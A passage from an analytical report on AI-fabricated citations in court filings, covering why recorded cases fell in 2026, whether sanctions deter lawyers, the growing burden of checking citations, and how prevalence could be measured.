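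These figures don't show that people without a lawyer make more mistakes per filing, because the collections don't record how many filings each group made. Definitions also differ. Lee counts suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. In February 2025, Lee knew of only two or three British cases. A separate search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) shows that the search covered more than citations. In one of those cases, a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement.

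### Why the count fell in 2026

Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 decisions to 435 and then 376 (see Section 4), and by 23 November he had 117 from the fourth quarter. The first drop, of 27, could be chance, because two quarters of this size would typically differ by about 30 if decisions arrived at random at a steady rate. The drop of 86 from the first quarter to the third is hard to explain by chance.

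Late reporting explains some of the fall. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so the database now lists about 944 decisions from before 2026. At the end of December 2025 it had 712, which means about a quarter of the decisions had not yet reached Charlotin. He told Bloomberg Government at the time that keeping up was starting to feel like "a bit too much". Decisions are still arriving late. He added 150 between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of them must date from before October because the fourth quarter accounts for only 117. The fourth-quarter figure is therefore of little use for now. But even if late additions raised the third-quarter figure by 10%, it would reach only about 414, so recorded decisions probably did fall.

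Charlotin's main explanation for the fall in cases, better models and tools, is plausible because the best models of 2026 rarely invent citations when they can search (see Section 3). Lawyers are also using AI more, so a fall in cases suggests an even larger fall per AI-assisted brief. The timing fits less well, because judges often rule months after a filing, and many decisions from mid-2026 therefore concern papers written around the turn of the year. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the free version of ChatGPT invented more citations at that time than it had in mid-2024. Better models can explain the fall only if many people had by then switched to stronger models or turned on search.

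More checking could also have helped, but nobody has measured it. Florida's rule can't have contributed much, because it covers one state and took effect two weeks before the third quarter began. Checking by opponents could raise the count, because catching more fakes leads to more decisions. It could also lower the count, because a lawyer who withdraws a brief after a private warning may never appear in a decision.

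Judges may also be writing about the problem less. On 14 August 2026, the Fifth Circuit found that the briefs in *Guerra Quezada v. United States* contained a quotation it could not find and attributed a dissenter's words to the majority. The court rejected the poorly supported arguments but took no further action and did not mention AI. On the same day, an Arizona appeals court struck out an apparently false quotation in *Boettcher v. Boettcher* and imposed no sanction. ComplexDiscovery notes that neither opinion attributes the errors to AI, so Charlotin could reasonably leave both out of his count. If judges increasingly deal with false citations this way, the count will fall even if the number of bad briefs doesn't.

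The errors may be getting harder to spot. Calvert (2026) warns in *A Ceaseless Struggle* about false claims and quotations that are difficult to discover. Misrepresented authorities appeared in 42% of the matters that Demir counted in the database (see Section 5), but that figure covers all years, so it doesn't show a trend. Of 50 entries in Charlotin's list dated 4 to 17 November 2025, 39 included something wholly invented, and 11 involved only subtler errors such as false quotations. Repeating that count for November 2026 would be an easy first test of whether the mix has changed.

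Better tools probably account for the largest part of the fall, and late reporting probably makes the fall look larger than it is. The evidence doesn't rule out a shift to errors that judges miss, which would be the most worrying explanation.

### Whether penalties deter anyone

The record since *Mata* gives little sign that sanctions deter fabricated citations. Castel's 2023 ruling was famous, yet the cases multiplied two years later, even as penalties grew. In April 2025, a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government. That December, a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, and the largest awards, which repaid opponents' fees, were higher. The number of recorded decisions kept rising into early 2026, but far more people were using AI by then, and there might have been even more cases without the penalties.

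Courts also rarely penalize self-represented people, who are the largest group. They account for 29 of the 50 entries from November 2025. The database lists a warning or no consequence for 26 of them, and only one had to pay anything, which was $100. Of the 19 lawyers, ten faced something more serious than a warning, such as a fine, a referral or an order to explain themselves. If penalties work, lawyers' share of the cases should therefore shrink, and Liu and colleagues report that the self-represented share has risen every year. But this may also be because lawyers bought better tools while more people without a lawyer started using free ones.

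The size of the fine needed to deter a lawyer can be estimated roughly. Suppose that a full check takes a little over seven hours, as in Section 5, and that the lawyer values the time at $400 an hour, or about $2,870. Let *q* be the chance that the unchecked brief contains a fake and *d* the chance that someone catches it. On money alone, checking is worthwhile only if

$$\text{fine} > \frac{2{,}870}{q \times d}$$

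If there is a 22% chance of a fake and a 50% chance of getting caught, a fine has to exceed about $26,000 to deter lawyers. If a better tool cuts the chance of a fake to 4%, the fine has to exceed $143,000. The same fine therefore deters less as tools improve, unless courts get better at catching fakes. Bloomberg Government quotes Pfefferkorn as wondering whether it would take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers take notice.

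This calculation leaves out embarrassment, bar discipline and the lawyer's conscience, which probably matter more to most lawyers than a fine. Lawyers who bill by the hour can also charge the client for the time spent checking citations. But the calculation suggests that courts would do better to raise the chance of detection than to keep raising fines. Detection also works on self-represented people, whom judges are reluctant to fine.

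### Why checking may take more work even as models improve

Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of checking will grow even if error rates fall. Newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document (see Section 3), and the cases are less familiar, so they take longer to verify. Cheaper drafting may also lead to more filings. They compare this to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it.

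The argument works because someone has to look up the real citations as well as the fake ones. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs with 15 citations each, and 4% of the citations are fake. At two minutes per lookup, checking all 15,000 takes 500 hours and finds 600 fakes. Now suppose AI raises the number of briefs to 1,200 and the citations in each to 20, while the share of fakes halves to 2%. Checking all 24,000 citations then takes 800 hours, 60% more than before, and finds 480 fakes, 20% fewer.

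Whether this happens depends mostly on how much the number of filings grows, which Liu and colleagues predict but do not measure. Their evidence on longer citation lists comes from free ChatGPT models up to late 2025. Courts can also limit the length of briefs, and software can do the first lookup with almost no human effort, but reading is much harder to speed up. If the remaining errors are mostly misrepresented cases, judges and opponents will have to read more decisions to find them, so the prediction seems more likely to hold for reading than for lookups.

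When the person who files a brief doesn't check its citations, people with little time for the work have to do it. In July 2025, a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained only one real case, which the other side had supplied. The judge wrote that one of the country's busiest courts had "scant resources" for finding false citations.

### How common the problem really is

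Charlotin's judgement that there aren't many cases (see Section 4) deserves some weight because he offers an automated citation checker, and his business would benefit if the problem were larger. Social Science Space also describes the 719 decisions then in the database as a tiny fraction of American litigation.

Liu and colleagues cite 633,000 civil cases pending in the federal courts in 2025. The 720 federal decisions that Charlotin had listed by June 2026 come to about one for every 880 of those cases. This ratio is a rough indication of scale rather than an error rate, because the decisions cover three years and include criminal cases, and one lawsuit can involve dozens of filings. Nobody knows how many fabricated citations went unnoticed or how many filings people wrote with AI. The true share of AI-assisted briefs with a fabricated citation could be several times higher or lower.

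Researchers could find out whether fabricated citations are becoming less common by checking a random sample of filings instead of waiting for judges to complain. To detect a fall from 1% of filings containing them to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 filings from each period. With 20 citations per filing, that would mean 188,000 lookups. Software could do most of them, leaving roughly 18,800 unmatched citations for people to check, or about 630 hours of work at two minutes each. If researchers also recorded who filed each paper and when, they could see whether lawyers improved faster than self-represented people, and whether the improvement followed new models or new penalties.

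Some of the explanations for the fall are easier to test. Charlotin could publish the date he added each decision, which would let others correct for late reporting. Westlaw and Lexis could release quarterly counts of the decisions that carry their warnings. In early June 2026, Westlaw had 797 such decisions and Lexis had 889, while Charlotin's database had 1,058 American decisions. No collection is complete, but a fall in all three would be more convincing than a fall in one. Lawyer Ex Machina also describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make courts report AI-related sanctions to the office that administers the federal courts. That would give better figures on penalties, though not on errors that judges miss or let pass.

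Florida is the best place to test whether a rule works. Before June 2026, some of its local courts required disclosure or certification and others didn't. Now all of them require the same promise. Researchers could sample filings from both groups before and after the change. If false citations fell only in the courts that had no earlier requirement, the promise probably helped. If they fell equally everywhere, better tools are the more likely cause.
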